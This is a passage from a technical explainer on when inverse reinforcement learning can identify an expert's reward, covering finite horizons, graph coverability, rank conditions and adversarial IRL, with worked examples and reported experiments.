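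The main theorem applies to weakly identifiable MDPs whose graphs are strongly connected. If the graph is T₀-coverable, the MDP is strongly identifiable at any horizon T of at least 2T₀. If the graph is not coverable, the MDP is not strongly identifiable at any horizon. Kim and colleagues define the horizon as the number of transitions between state-action pairs, so a horizon of T allows T + 1 actions. In the example, T₀ = 2, so the theorem guarantees strong identifiability from a horizon of 4, or five actions, although two actions were enough.

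The factor of two comes from allowing the expert T₀ steps to reach the covering vertex and another T₀ to reach every vertex from there. Take two rewards that give every path the same total up to a constant, and let D(s,a) be their difference at the vertex (s,a). We want to show that D is constant. In a T₀-coverable graph, the expert can also reach every vertex in any larger number of steps, since every vertex has a predecessor. So she can reach any vertex w with j steps left, for every j up to T₀. Complete paths that share the same beginning up to w have the same total of D, so D also has the same total over every j-step completion from w. The same is true of completions with j − 1 steps. Subtracting the two totals shows that D has the same value at every vertex she can reach from w in exactly j steps. Now let w be the covering vertex and j = T₀. She can reach every vertex from w in exactly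 T₀ steps, so D is constant.

### A rotation that hides part of the reward

If both actions in the example instead switch state, perhaps by two different roads, an expert who starts at A is at B after one step, at A after two, and so on, whatever she chooses. The path-count matrix has rank 3 at a horizon of two actions and at every longer horizon. Raising both rewards at A by 1 raises every path reward by the same amount, the number of times she is at A. We can still infer from her behaviour which road she prefers in each state and by how much, but not whether she would rather be at A or at B. That preference would matter if she had the option to stay.

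This graph is periodic because all its cycles have even length. A graph is aperiodic if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. Kim and colleagues prove that a strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic. If it has cycles of lengths 2 and 3, for example, the expert can use up any number of steps from 2 upwards by going round them, so whichever vertex she heads for, she can arrive after the same number of steps. Conversely, if she can reach every vertex in exactly t steps, she can also reach every vertex in t + 1. She can therefore return to her first vertex after either t or t + 1 steps, and since no whole number above 1 divides both, the graph is aperiodic.

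A single self-loop, where some action leaves the state unchanged, is a cycle of length 1, so it makes the whole graph aperiodic. Every periodic graph resembles the rotation in that its vertices fall into k groups and each step leads from one group to the next, so the step number alone determines which group the expert is in.

### Why the infinite-horizon ambiguity disappears

Over an infinite horizon, the softmax expert's policy leaves one free number for every state, even in a deterministic MDP with self-loops. The result of Kim and colleagues does not contradict this, because an expert who knows that the end is coming changes her behaviour as it approaches. Write π₁ and v₁ for her policy and value function with one action left, and π₂ and v₂ for those with two left. Then

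λ log π₁(a|s) = r(s,a) − v₁(s)

λ log π₂(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ v₁(s') − v₂(s)

The first equation gives the reward except for one unknown per state, v₁(s), so at this point we are no better off than before. But the same r appears in both equations. Subtract the first from the second, and compare two actions a and b that lead from s to the states s_a and s_b:

λ log (π₂(a|s)/π₂(b|s)) − λ log (π₁(a|s)/π₁(b|s)) = γ (v₁(s_a) − v₁(s_b))

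The left-hand side is observable, so the change in her behaviour between the two steps gives the difference in value between two states. If she can either stay or move, one such comparison at A gives v₁(A) − v₁(B), which determines the whole reward up to a constant. But if both actions switch state, they always lead to the same next state, so s_a = s_b and the equation becomes 0 = 0, which gives no information about the values.

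The flat reward and the shaped reward built from v = (1, 0) gave the same behaviour over an infinite horizon with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, but if the expert starts at A and acts only twice, her last choice distinguishes them. Under the flat reward, she chooses each action half of the time at both steps. Under the shaped reward, her first choice is also even, but at her last step only the immediate reward counts, as it did when "move" was broken, so she favours "move" if she is at A. Her log-odds of moving from A are then 0.9 higher than under the flat reward, and dividing by γ gives v₁(A) − v₁(B) = 1.

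A finite horizon does this only if the reward stays the same at every step. If the reward can change between steps, r no longer cancels in the subtraction, and Cao and colleagues show that one number can be chosen freely for every state at every step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to continuous states and actions, where the ambiguity is exactly potential shaping plus changes to the reward on events of probability zero. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay call the recovery of time-varying rewards "highly ill-posed" and add assumptions, for instance that the reward changes only rarely. The problem is also visible in the graph. A time-dependent reward is an ordinary reward on states that include a clock, and the graph of these states has no cycles because an expert can never return to an earlier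 time.

The observer must also know the reward the expert gets for the state she ends in. Kim and colleagues set this terminal reward to zero, and Cao and colleagues allow any known one. If it is unknown, all of the ambiguity returns. Shaping the reward with a potential changes a path's total reward by an amount that depends on where the path starts and ends, and an unknown terminal reward can cancel the part that depends on the end.

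Because the policy differs at every step, the observer needs many separate runs instead of one long record, as Cao and colleagues point out. But the changing policy also lets the observer check the model. With three actions from A in the stay-and-move example, the policy supplies five independent numbers, one at the first step and two at each of the others. The reward has only three unknowns apart from the constant, so most policies do not fit any reward that stays the same at every step.

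### Two tests, and how long the horizon must be

For a strongly connected graph, Kim and colleagues test whether the greatest common divisor of all the cycle lengths is 1, using an algorithm that Eric Denardo published in 1977. A common way to calculate the divisor is to label every vertex with its distance from some chosen vertex, compute label(u) + 1 − label(w) for each edge from u to w, and take the greatest common divisor of the results. A self-loop contributes 1, so the answer is then 1. When both actions switch state, the edges contribute 0 and 2, so the answer is 2. Time and memory grow in proportion to the number of edges. A deterministic maze with 10,000 cells and four actions has 160,000 edges, so the test is practically instant.

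Their second test does not require strong connectivity. It puts the transition probabilities between the |V| vertices in a matrix, raises it to the power |V|² by repeated squaring, and checks that the rows for the starting vertices contain no zeros. This power is high enough because |V|² steps are always enough for a coverable graph. If the check succeeds and the MDP is weakly identifiable, then it is strongly identifiable at every sufficiently long horizon. The test takes time of order |V|³ log |V| and memory of order |V|². That is roughly 10¹⁵ operations for the same maze, so checking for strong connectivity first is worthwhile.

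Neither test determines how long the horizon must be, and 2|V|² is too large to be a useful guide, at more than three billion steps for the maze. Cao and colleagues give much better figures for deterministic MDPs. If the expert can stay put in her starting state and can reach every state within d moves, d + 1 actions are enough. In the stay-and-move example, d = 1, so the formula gives the two actions we needed. If she cannot stay put but can return to her starting state by cycles of lengths R and R' with no common factor, d + RR' actions are enough.

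Cao and colleagues illustrate the second formula with three states. A leads to B or C, B leads only to A, and C leads only to B. The cycles through A have lengths 2 and 3 and d = 1, so seven actions suffice. The theorem of Kim and colleagues requires eleven, since the graph is 5-coverable. Writing out the path-count matrix shows that five are enough and four are not.

### Graphs that are not strongly connected

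Many tasks contain steps that the expert cannot undo, so their graphs are not strongly connected. Kim and colleagues proved that coverability is still sufficient for such graphs, but left open which condition is both necessary and sufficient.

For a single starting state, Cao and colleagues settle whether some horizon is long enough, in a version of their paper written after that of Kim and colleagues. They prove that the reward is identifiable only if there is some number of steps in which the expert can reach every state from the start. The reason is again potential shaping. Otherwise, for every horizon, there is a state z in which she cannot be after her last action. Shaping the reward with a potential of 1 at z and 0 elsewhere adds terms that cancel along every path except at its two ends. All paths share the starting state and none ends at z, so every path reward changes by the same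 amount and her behaviour does not change.

In a deterministic MDP this condition is also sufficient. If the agent can reach every state in both t and t + 1 steps, it can return to the start in either number of steps. These two cycle lengths have no common factor greater than 1, so the formula d + RR' applies. Coverability is therefore necessary and sufficient when there is one starting state, whether or not the MDP is strongly connected.

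Kim and colleagues say that coverability is not necessary for these graphs, which is true if there are several starting states. Suppose the expert starts at X or Y, can stay there for as long as she likes, and can move from either to Z, where she remains. She can't get from X to Y or from Y to X, so neither start covers the graph. But the paths from each start fix the reward there relative to Z, so together they determine the rewards at all three states relative to one another.

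*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives a polynomial-time test for whether such an MDP is strongly identifiable, for any given finite horizon and any set of starting states. The test also works when transitions are random. It requires a linear algebra calculation and can't be done by inspecting the graph, but for practical purposes it answers the question.

A starting state that the expert leaves immediately and can never re-enter always fails these conditions, because adding a constant to all its rewards changes the total reward of every path by the same amount. This failure is fairly harmless, since the constant could affect the expert's choices only if she could return to that state.

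### Which environments qualify

Kim and colleagues list physics simulators such as MuJoCo and ThreeDWorld, mazes, household robot navigation and some investment problems as environments with strongly connected graphs. But the theorem also requires weak identifiability, which they prove only for deterministic transitions, and not all of these environments are deterministic.

The investment problems are the clearest failures. An investor decides whether to buy, but the next price depends largely on chance, so she cannot choose her path and the formula for path frequencies doesn't apply.

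Physics simulators are a harder case. Given the exact positions, velocities and applied forces, a simulator normally computes a single next state. Kim and colleagues reasonably expect a resting state where applying no force changes nothing, which would supply the self-loop. But the theorem requires both deterministic transitions and, for the path-count matrix, a finite list of states, and positions and velocities are real numbers. Rounding them to a grid makes the list finite, but two situations in the same cell can then lead to different cells, so the transitions look random again.

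A household robot that plans over a map of rooms and doorways comes closer to a deterministic MDP. Its wheels slip and people leave chairs in the way, but it nearly always reaches the room it was heading for. The theorem does not cover stochastic MDPs, so it does not show whether nearly deterministic transitions are enough for the guarantee to hold.

Mazes fit this class best. For a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its route past cheese, scents and traps, Kim and colleagues recommend designing the maze so that the mouse can stand still. The advice is sound. Suppose the maze is laid out on a square grid, with cells coloured alternately black and white like a chessboard. If the mouse has to move to a neighbouring cell at every step, it changes colour every time, so every cycle has even length, and no amount of data would show whether it likes the black cells more than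 the white ones. A pause in any cell breaks this alternation, as does an attempt to walk into a wall, if the model counts that as a step.

Being able to stand still does not meet the other conditions. The mouse must know when the trial will end, because the reward can be identified only from how the mouse's choices change as the end approaches. If the experimenter stops the trial at random, with the same probability after each step, the mouse faces an infinite-horizon problem with a discount factor, and the reward again has one free number per state. Much the same is true if the mouse cannot count its remaining steps. Its reward must also stay the same throughout the trial, which is doubtful if it gets less hungry as it eats.

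If the mouse eats the cheese, the state also has to record whether the cheese is still there. Unless someone replaces the cheese, the mouse cannot return to a state with cheese, so the graph is no longer strongly connected. The result of Cao and colleagues still applies if the mouse can stand still at the start and reach every combination of position and cheese from there within d moves. The result then requires d + 1 steps.

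A route through a road network is nearly deterministic if the states are junctions, and if the network is strongly connected, a triangle of streets is enough to break the chessboard pattern. But drivers stop when they arrive rather than after a fixed number of junctions. Puzzles with a limited number of moves are a closer match, because the rules fix the outcomes and the player can see how many moves remain. The timing condition can still fail in these puzzles. If the board of a sliding-tile puzzle is coloured like a chessboard, the empty square changes colour with every move, so the designer would have to add a "pass" button before the whole reward could be inferred from the player's moves.

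## Stochastic MDPs with a finite horizon and an unchanging reward

In a stochastic MDP with a known finite horizon and an unchanging reward, the expert's behaviour can be enough to determine the reward, but only if her actions change her odds of reaching different states. Kim and colleagues give a counterexample in which every action in every state leads to a state drawn uniformly at random. The reward is c everywhere except in one state, where it is c + 10 whatever the expert does. Her actions can't make that state more likely, so she picks them at random to maximise entropy. An expert with a reward of c everywhere does the same, so the two rewards can't be told apart, whatever the horizon and however many runs are observed.

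In this example, all paths are equally likely, and the expert's behaviour does not determine even the rewards of whole paths. Kim and colleagues use the example to correct a common mistake in the IRL literature, the assumption that a path's probability is always proportional to exp(R/λ) times its transition probabilities, where R is the path's reward. With λ = 1 and no discounting, that formula would make a path about 22,000 times as likely for every extra visit to the better state.

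### Comparing two rewards step by step

Let the expert take T actions, at times 0 to T − 1, and then receive a known terminal reward g(s). Her policy π_t and value function v_t now depend on the time, and the softmax rule gives

r(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γ E[v_{t+1}(s')], with v_T = g

Suppose that a second reward explains the same policy in every state at every time. Subtract one equation from the other, and the log π terms cancel. Write D(s,a) for the difference between the two rewards and Δ_t(s) for the difference between the two value functions. Then for every t,

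D(s,a) = Δ_t(s) − γ E[Δ_{t+1}(s')], with Δ_T = 0

The left-hand side does not depend on t because neither reward changes over time. At the last step the equation is D(s,a) = Δ_{T−1}(s), so D cannot depend on the action and we can write it as D(s). One step earlier, the equation is D(s) = Δ_{T−2}(s) − γ E[D(s')]. Only the last term could vary with the action, so E[D(s')] must be the same for all actions in s. Similarly, each earlier step t requires E[Δ_{t+1}(s')] to be the same for all actions in s.

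In the two-state example, the expert can stay at A or move to B, so D(A) = D(B), which confirms that two actions are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. In the example of Kim and colleagues, E[D(s')] is the average of D over all states whichever action the expert takes, so all the conditions hold automatically and D can be any function of the state.

In the unreliable version of the example, each action has its intended effect only 51 per cent of the time. The two actions give the same expected D only if D(A) = D(B), so the reward is still identifiable despite the randomness. But the randomness makes the inferred reward sensitive to errors in the expert's log-odds, because the observer infers the difference in value between A and B by dividing a change in those log-odds by 0.02γ. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, an error of 0.1 in the log-odds becomes an error of 5.6 in the reward.

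### The exact condition

At any given time, these equations hold only for states the expert can be in at that time. Cao and colleagues therefore assume "full access", meaning that the expert can, from her starting state, be in any state when she takes her last action. This ensures that D depends everywhere on the state alone.

Take any plan for choosing actions and add up the equations along it, each discounted by γ^t. The Δ terms cancel in pairs, leaving

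E[D(s₀) + γD(s₁) + … + γ^(T−1) D(s_{T−1})] = Δ₀(s₀)

The right-hand side is the same for every plan, so the expected total of D must be too. We can describe each plan by a list of |S| numbers, the expected discounted visits to each state. An MDP has full action rank if |S| of these lists are linearly independent. Cao and colleagues prove that, given full access and a known terminal reward, the policy determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the MDP has full action rank. This is because full action rank means that only a constant D has the same expected total under every plan. Otherwise, some non-constant D does too, and adding it to the reward doesn't change the expert's behaviour.

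The plans must include ones that choose each action according to the state reached. Cao and colleagues define the lists using sequences of actions, but they note elsewhere that an "action" can be a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the "only if" half of the theorem needs this reading. Suppose the expert starts at S, where she can stay or leave, and leaving takes her to X or Y with equal probability. At X and Y she can stay or switch to the other. Under any fixed sequence of actions, X and Y are equally likely at every time, so these sequences cannot distinguish the reward at X from the reward at Y. A plan that stays at X and switches from Y can distinguish them, and the reward is identifiable when the expert takes three actions.

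In a deterministic MDP, the lists are discounted counts of the states along each path, and Cao and colleagues derive their results about self-loops and cycles from this theorem. They extend those results to random transitions when every state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. The observer can then combine the equations for several actions, some with negative weights, to mimic an action whose outcome is certain. In the 51 per cent example, 25.5 times "stay" minus 24.5 times "move" acts like an action that always leads from A back to A. The horizons that are long enough in the deterministic case are then long enough here too. The condition on the number of actions is sufficient but not necessary, and it fails at S, which has two actions and three possible next states.

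### A test that avoids listing plans

A 5 × 5 grid with four actions and a horizon of 15 has 268 million fixed sequences of the 14 actions that affect which states the expert visits, not counting plans that react to chance. Shehab and colleagues go back to the equations for each step and treat the reward and all the values v_t as unknowns. This gives at most 1,500 linear equations in 475 unknowns for the grid.

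The observer keeps the equations for states the expert can reach at each time, sets the log π terms to zero, and solves. The reward part of each solution is a change to the reward that leaves the expert's behaviour the same. If the only such changes are constants, the MDP is strongly identifiable. This test runs in polynomial time and does not need full access. The observer can also test the model by restoring the actual log π terms, since the equations then have a solution exactly when some unchanging reward explains the policy.

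Shehab and colleagues add an "almost-strong" kind of identifiability between the weak and strong kinds of Kim and colleagues. It means that behaviour determines all path rewards up to one constant shared by every starting state. Suppose the expert starts in one of two rooms with no door between them. Her behaviour may determine the path rewards within each room, which is weak identifiability, but it can't show whether the paths in one room are worth more than those in the other. Weak and almost-strong identifiability are harder to check than strong identifiability, because the observer has to confirm that each reward change that behaviour doesn't reveal adds the same amount to every possible path. The number of paths typically grows exponentially with the horizon, and checking them one at a time reduces the memory needed but not the time.

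In 2024, Shehab and colleagues ran experiments on a 5 × 5 grid where each action worked with probability 0.9 and otherwise sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell or left it in place. An interior cell has five possible next states and only four actions, so the sufficient condition of Cao and colleagues fails. The reward was still strongly identifiable from every starting cell under the exact test. It was no longer identifiable when they removed the chance of staying in place, because the grid then has the periodic chessboard pattern. In another version, a wall forced an agent starting in the bottom left corner to go straight up the left-hand column. The observer could not determine how rewards in that column compared with those in the rest of the grid, because the agent passed through the column's cells at fixed times whatever it chose.

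Knowing something about the form of the reward can remove this kind of ambiguity. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + … + w_k f_k(s,a), with unknown weights. A hidden change to the reward then matters only if it is also a weighted sum of the features. Shehab and colleagues placed a burger joint and a charging station in the grid with the wall, and used the distance to each as the two features. The reward was strongly identifiable in all four placements they show. In three of them, the policy determined even the constant, because no combination of the two distances is the same in every cell. But if the landmarks are in opposite corners, the two distances add up to 8 in every cell, so the constant remains free.

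### How many runs the weights need

When the features are known, we can also say how much data is enough. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a softmax expert with a finite horizon and d unknown weights. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. Errors count most in combinations of weights that strongly affect behaviour. If transitions are deterministic and the expert fits the model, the squared error is of order λd/n, and no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The theorem requires every change in the weights to change the expert's behaviour, but it doesn't require her to visit every state often.

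Two methods for estimating the reward weights give the same answer when transitions are deterministic but can differ when transitions are random. The first finds weights whose optimal policy has the same average feature totals as the expert's runs. This problem is convex, so every local optimum is global. The second, maximum likelihood, uses the expert's choices directly but is not convex in general.

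In the 51 per cent example, suppose the expert takes two actions starting from A, and the only unknown is a small difference in reward between B and A. Her first choice is 50 times less sensitive to the reward than it would be with fully reliable actions, so maximum likelihood needs about 2,500 times as many runs for the same accuracy. Matching averages needs about six million times as many, because it infers her choice from how often she ends up at B, which depends almost entirely on chance. It is an open question whether any method is both as accurate as possible and computationally feasible under random transitions, even for MDPs with a small table of states.

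### Rewards that change over time

If the reward can change at every step, all of the ambiguity returns. In a 2025 follow-up, Shehab and colleagues look for the simplest changing reward that explains the policy, using two definitions of simplicity.

The first is that the reward changes as few times as possible. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm starts with the last action and works backwards, extending the stretch of time over which a single reward explains the policy. When no single reward can explain a longer stretch, the algorithm records a switch and starts a new one. It finds each switch by bisection, solving about log T systems of linear equations. They prove that no other explanation has fewer switches and that the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

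Each stretch can safely be extended as far as possible because the values of the states at its end do not affect whether one reward can explain it. The published proof of this step adjusts the reward only at the end of the stretch, so the reward would change within the stretch. Potential shaping fixes this, because if the end values change by w(s), adding w(s) − γE[w(s')] to the reward at every step keeps the policy the same.

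The theorem guarantees the fewest switches, which may not be the true ones. In Kim and colleagues' example, if a different state becomes the better one halfway through, the expert still picks her actions at random, so the algorithm detects no switch.

When the observer has recorded runs instead of the exact policy, the method puts an error band around each estimated log-probability and searches for the simplest reward that fits within the bands. Shehab and colleagues tested it on a 5 × 5 grid with five actions, 50 steps and five switches at random times, averaging over ten random rewards. They scored the agreement between the true and recovered intervals on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.

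| Runs observed | Switches found | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

With too little data, the method finds too few switches, because a simpler reward fits within the wider bands. A grid of only 25 cells requires a very large amount of data, because the policy can differ at every step and the observer has to estimate it separately for 1,250 combinations of cell and time. With 200,000 runs, or about 8,000 visits per combination, the band for an action with probability one fifth still extends about 0.14 either way, and some of the switches changed the rewards by no more than 0.1.

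The second definition of simplicity is that the reward at each time is a weighted sum of the same few features, and only the weights change. The observer doesn't need to know the features. If each column of a matrix holds the reward at one time, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute. They do not prove that this finds the smallest rank or the true features.

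Shehab and colleagues tested their method with an agent whose interest in a "home" cell and a "water" cell drifted over time. Many sets of features describe the same rewards, so they aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. The two sets looked close. The transfer test is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the choice of features. They learned rewards from the exact policy in an open grid, computed the best policies for these rewards in two altered grids, and measured how well those policies predicted an agent with the true reward. In a grid with added barriers, the log-likelihood was −1.252 for the learned rewards, −1.250 for the true reward and −1.285 for reusing the old policy. In a grid with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave, the figures were −1.244, −1.222 and −1.302, respectively. Two earlier IRL methods did worse than the new one in both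 grids, and with the barriers they did worse than reusing the old policy. One of them assumes a constant reward, so it could not have represented the drift.

### Tasks with a known end

The class suits tasks that people repeat many times with a fixed number of decisions, such as games with a set number of rounds or laboratory experiments with identical trials. Another candidate is a shop that has to clear its seasonal stock by a fixed date. Suppose it sells at most one item a day, and the price affects the chance of a sale. Although the stock never goes back up, the shop can have any amount left on the last day if the season is long enough to sell everything and a sale is never certain. Because the price changes the odds of going from k items to k − 1, D then has to be the same at both levels. The seller's reward must also stay the same all season, which excludes a seller who grows anxious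 as the date approaches.

If the observer assumes the wrong terminal reward, they will infer the wrong reward for selling, and the test of the model won't detect the mistake because the equations still have an exact solution. Suppose the shop can sell leftover items to a clearance firm for 3 each, but the observer assumes they are worthless. With γ = 1, the observer will underestimate the reward for every sale by 3. The seller gives up 3 by selling an item before the end, and the observer can only explain her reluctance by a lower reward for selling.

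A recording that stops too early has the same effect, because the value of the remaining steps acts as an unknown terminal reward. In the reliable two-state example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the expert earns 1 for each step she begins at B and 0 for each step she begins at A. If the recording omits her last action, the observer mistakes the future benefit of reaching B for an immediate reward and infers, up to a constant, a reward of 0.9 for any action that leads to B and 0 for any other.

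The mistake is worse if the expert does not know when the run will end. If she acts as though it will go on forever, her policy is the same at every step. An observer who assumes a known end and no terminal reward can then explain every step exactly with λ log π(a|s), the reward of an expert who ignores the future. If the MDP meets the conditions of Cao and colleagues, this is the only reward that fits, up to a constant.

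## MDPs in which the reward depends only on the state

Knowing that the reward depends only on the state can help the observer separate immediate reward from future value. This is useful when the expert expects to go on forever, because she then follows the same policy at every step and the observer can't learn from changes in her behaviour near the end of the task. The expert earns r(s) in state s whatever she does there, so she can prefer one action to another only because of where it leads. For a softmax expert with known λ and γ, the policy therefore determines the reward up to a constant, provided that her actions affect the next state in enough different ways.

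### What a choice between two actions reveals

With a state-only reward, the softmax rule gives, for every action a,

λ log π(a|s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') − v(s)

where the sum runs over next states s'. Subtract the same equation for another action b in the same state. Both r(s) and v(s) cancel, which leaves

λ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b)] v(s')

This equation is linear in v, and the observer knows everything else in it. Solving for v and substituting it into the first equation gives r.

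In the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, suppose the expert stays at A with probability 0.7. The log-odds of staying are log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. They equal 0.9 × (v(A) − v(B)), so v(A) − v(B) = 0.941. The expert can go to either state from either state, so starting at A instead of B changes only her immediate reward, and r(A) − r(B) is also 0.941.

The same number determines how often she stays at B. Staying there leads to the less valuable state, so the log-odds of staying must be −0.847, a probability of 0.3. The observer can check this against her recorded choices. If she stays at B half of the time, no state-only reward explains her behaviour, and the observer has to drop the state-only assumption or another part of the model.

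A policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free parameters, but a state-only reward has only |S| − 1 apart from the constant, so most policies fail the test. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward exists exactly when some v satisfies all the equations. If none does, they suggest using the least-squares solution for v, which in a certain sense makes the resulting reward depend on the action as little as possible.

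### The rank condition

The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when a matrix of differences in transition probabilities has rank |S| − 1. The matrix has one row for every state s and every action a other than a fixed reference action b, and each row contains the differences P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b) for all next states s'. Each row sums to zero, so adding a constant to v never changes the expert's log-odds, and the rank is at most |S| − 1.

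Cao and colleagues proved a slightly different form of this theorem, which requires that the constant vectors be the only vectors whose product with every row is zero. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) derived the rank version for an expert observed under two discount factors and pointed out that the two conditions are equivalent.

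One direction of the proof is immediate, because a rank of |S| − 1 determines v up to an additive constant. For the other direction, suppose that some non-constant function w also satisfies the equations with their left-hand sides set to zero. Then, in each state, the average of w over next states is the same for every action, so adding w(s) − γE[w(s')] to the reward keeps it state-only and leaves the policy unchanged. This addition can't be a constant, because it is at least (1 − γ) times the maximum of w where w is largest and at most (1 − γ) times the minimum where w is smallest.

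The condition fails if both actions in the two-state example have the same effect. The expert then chooses each action with equal probability, every row of the matrix is zero, and any pair of rewards for A and B is consistent with her choices. If the actions have the same effect only at B, her choice at A still gives the observer the one nonzero row needed. A single state can be enough even in a large MDP. If a traveller at a hub can go directly to any state, including the hub itself, her choices there determine the value of every state relative to the others.

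Variables outside the expert's control also break the condition. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current one, as with weather, customer demand and stock-market movements in their examples. The expert's actions today don't change the expected value of any function of tomorrow's weather, so any such function can serve as w. The observer may learn that a cyclist takes the covered path when it rains, but not how much she dislikes rainy days as such. This doesn't matter while she has no influence over the weather, but it does if the observer wants to predict whether she would move to a drier city.

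### Checking the rank with real data

The rank condition can hold by too small a margin to be useful in practice. In the 51 per cent version of the two-state example, the rank is still the required 1. But with the same gap of 0.941 between the two values, the expert would stay at A 50.4 per cent of the time, and the observer would need over 2,000 times as many visits to measure the gap equally well. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in v in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the constant. If the second smallest is tiny compared with the largest, small errors in the policy become large errors in the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a two-state example of the same problem for an expert observed in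 two environments, where a rank condition holds but the recovered reward performs badly in a third.

Rolland and colleagues also warn that when transition probabilities are estimated, small errors can easily change a matrix's rank. In Kim and colleagues' example, where every action leads to a uniformly random state, the true rank is zero, but sampling noise will almost always make the estimated matrix look as if it has full rank. It is safer to check whether the estimated matrix's second smallest singular value exceeds the largest plausible matrix norm of the estimation error. If it does, the true rank is |S| − 1, because an error can't change any singular value by more than the error's norm.

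### Linked states

If transitions are deterministic, each non-zero row contains a single 1 and a single −1, so it fixes the difference in value between two states that the expert can reach in one step from the same state. Two such states are linked, and if X is linked to Y and Y to Z, then X is linked to Z. The rank is |S| − 1 exactly when all states are linked. A computer can check this in almost no time, even for a large maze, by joining every two states that share a predecessor and testing whether the resulting graph is connected.

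As with a finite horizon, the chessboard maze fails if the mouse has to move at every step. Letting it pause in any one cell fixes this, here by linking the two colours. But the condition here is stricter. In Cao and colleagues' three-state example, A leads to B or C, C leads to B, and B leads to A. Five actions with a known end were enough, but on an infinite horizon only B and C are linked. Every visit to B leads straight to A, so the observer can't distinguish an extra reward of 1 at A from an extra reward of 0.9 at B.

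Cao and colleagues show that the same test works for random transitions if every state has as many independent actions as next states, the condition they also used for finite horizons. Otherwise one has to compute the rank.

### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced the idea of linked states in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a reward that would stay useful after the environment changed. They call a learned reward disentangled from a set of transition laws if it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under every law in the set.

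They illustrate the opposite with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The expert earns 1 on leaving A and loses 1 on leaving B, and both lead back to S. A reward of 1 for choosing a at S and −1 for choosing b produces the same behaviour. If the two actions are switched, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent with the second reward still chooses a and loses 1 under the expert's reward on every round trip, because its own reward depends on the action rather than the state. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward is state-only, any reward disentangled from all transition laws must be state-only too.

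Their algorithm, adversarial IRL, trains a policy π together with a classifier that tries to tell the expert's transitions from the policy's. The classifier gives a transition from s to s' under action a the following probability of coming from the expert:

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Both g and h are functions that the algorithm learns. The policy earns log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s), so it is solving a softmax problem with λ = 1 and f as the reward. When it matches the expert, the best classifier can only guess, so D is one half everywhere and f = log π(a|s). With deterministic transitions, this means

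g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γv(s') − v(s)

If all states are linked, the two sides can agree everywhere only if the shaping function h equals v up to a constant, and then g equals the reward r up to a constant. If g may depend on the action, it may not match the reward, since g = log π with h = 0 fits just as well.

In their 2017 experiments, Fu and colleagues first generated random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. The state-only version of their method recovered the true reward, and after the transition law changed, its policy did as well as one trained on the true reward. The version whose reward could depend on the action did only slightly better than choosing actions at random. Their proof of recovery doesn't cover these MDPs, because the transitions were stochastic, but the rank condition explains the result, since 48 rows of random differences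 almost certainly have rank 15.

They then tried two continuous tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze after the gap in the wall had moved from the left to the right. Only the state-only version of adversarial IRL got there consistently, while the versions with action-dependent rewards kept sending the point along the old, blocked route. In the other task, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then two of its front legs were shrunk and disabled. These are the average scores over five runs with the damaged ant:

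| What the ant used after the damage | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from adversarial IRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from an adversarial method that judges whole trajectories | −43.4 |
| The old policy, copied from the expert without learning a reward | −58.8 |

When trained on the learned reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. It still scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward, so the learned reward was useful but probably not equal to the true reward plus a constant.

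The restriction also reduced performance when the environment stayed the same. On Half-Cheetah, a running task, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840. The gap was much smaller on the other three tasks. One possible reason for the large gap on Half-Cheetah is that the task's usual reward includes a penalty for the force applied, which a function of the state alone can't represent.

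### Repairing the theorem

Fu and colleagues call a transition law decomposable if all states are linked, and their general theorem applies this condition to random transitions as well. Their proof requires γE[w(s')] − w(s) to be the same for every action, and they conclude from this that w must be equal at all states that can follow s. But when transitions are random, only the average of w over the next states has to be the same for every action. Cao and colleagues give the simplest counterexample, an MDP with a single action that can lead to any state. All its states are linked, but the agent has no choices, so its behavior reveals nothing about its reward. The correct replacement for decomposability is the rank condition.

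*f-IRL* (2020), a method that matches how often the expert visits each state, relies on the original condition to claim that it recovers a state-only reward up to a constant. The same correction applies to that claim.

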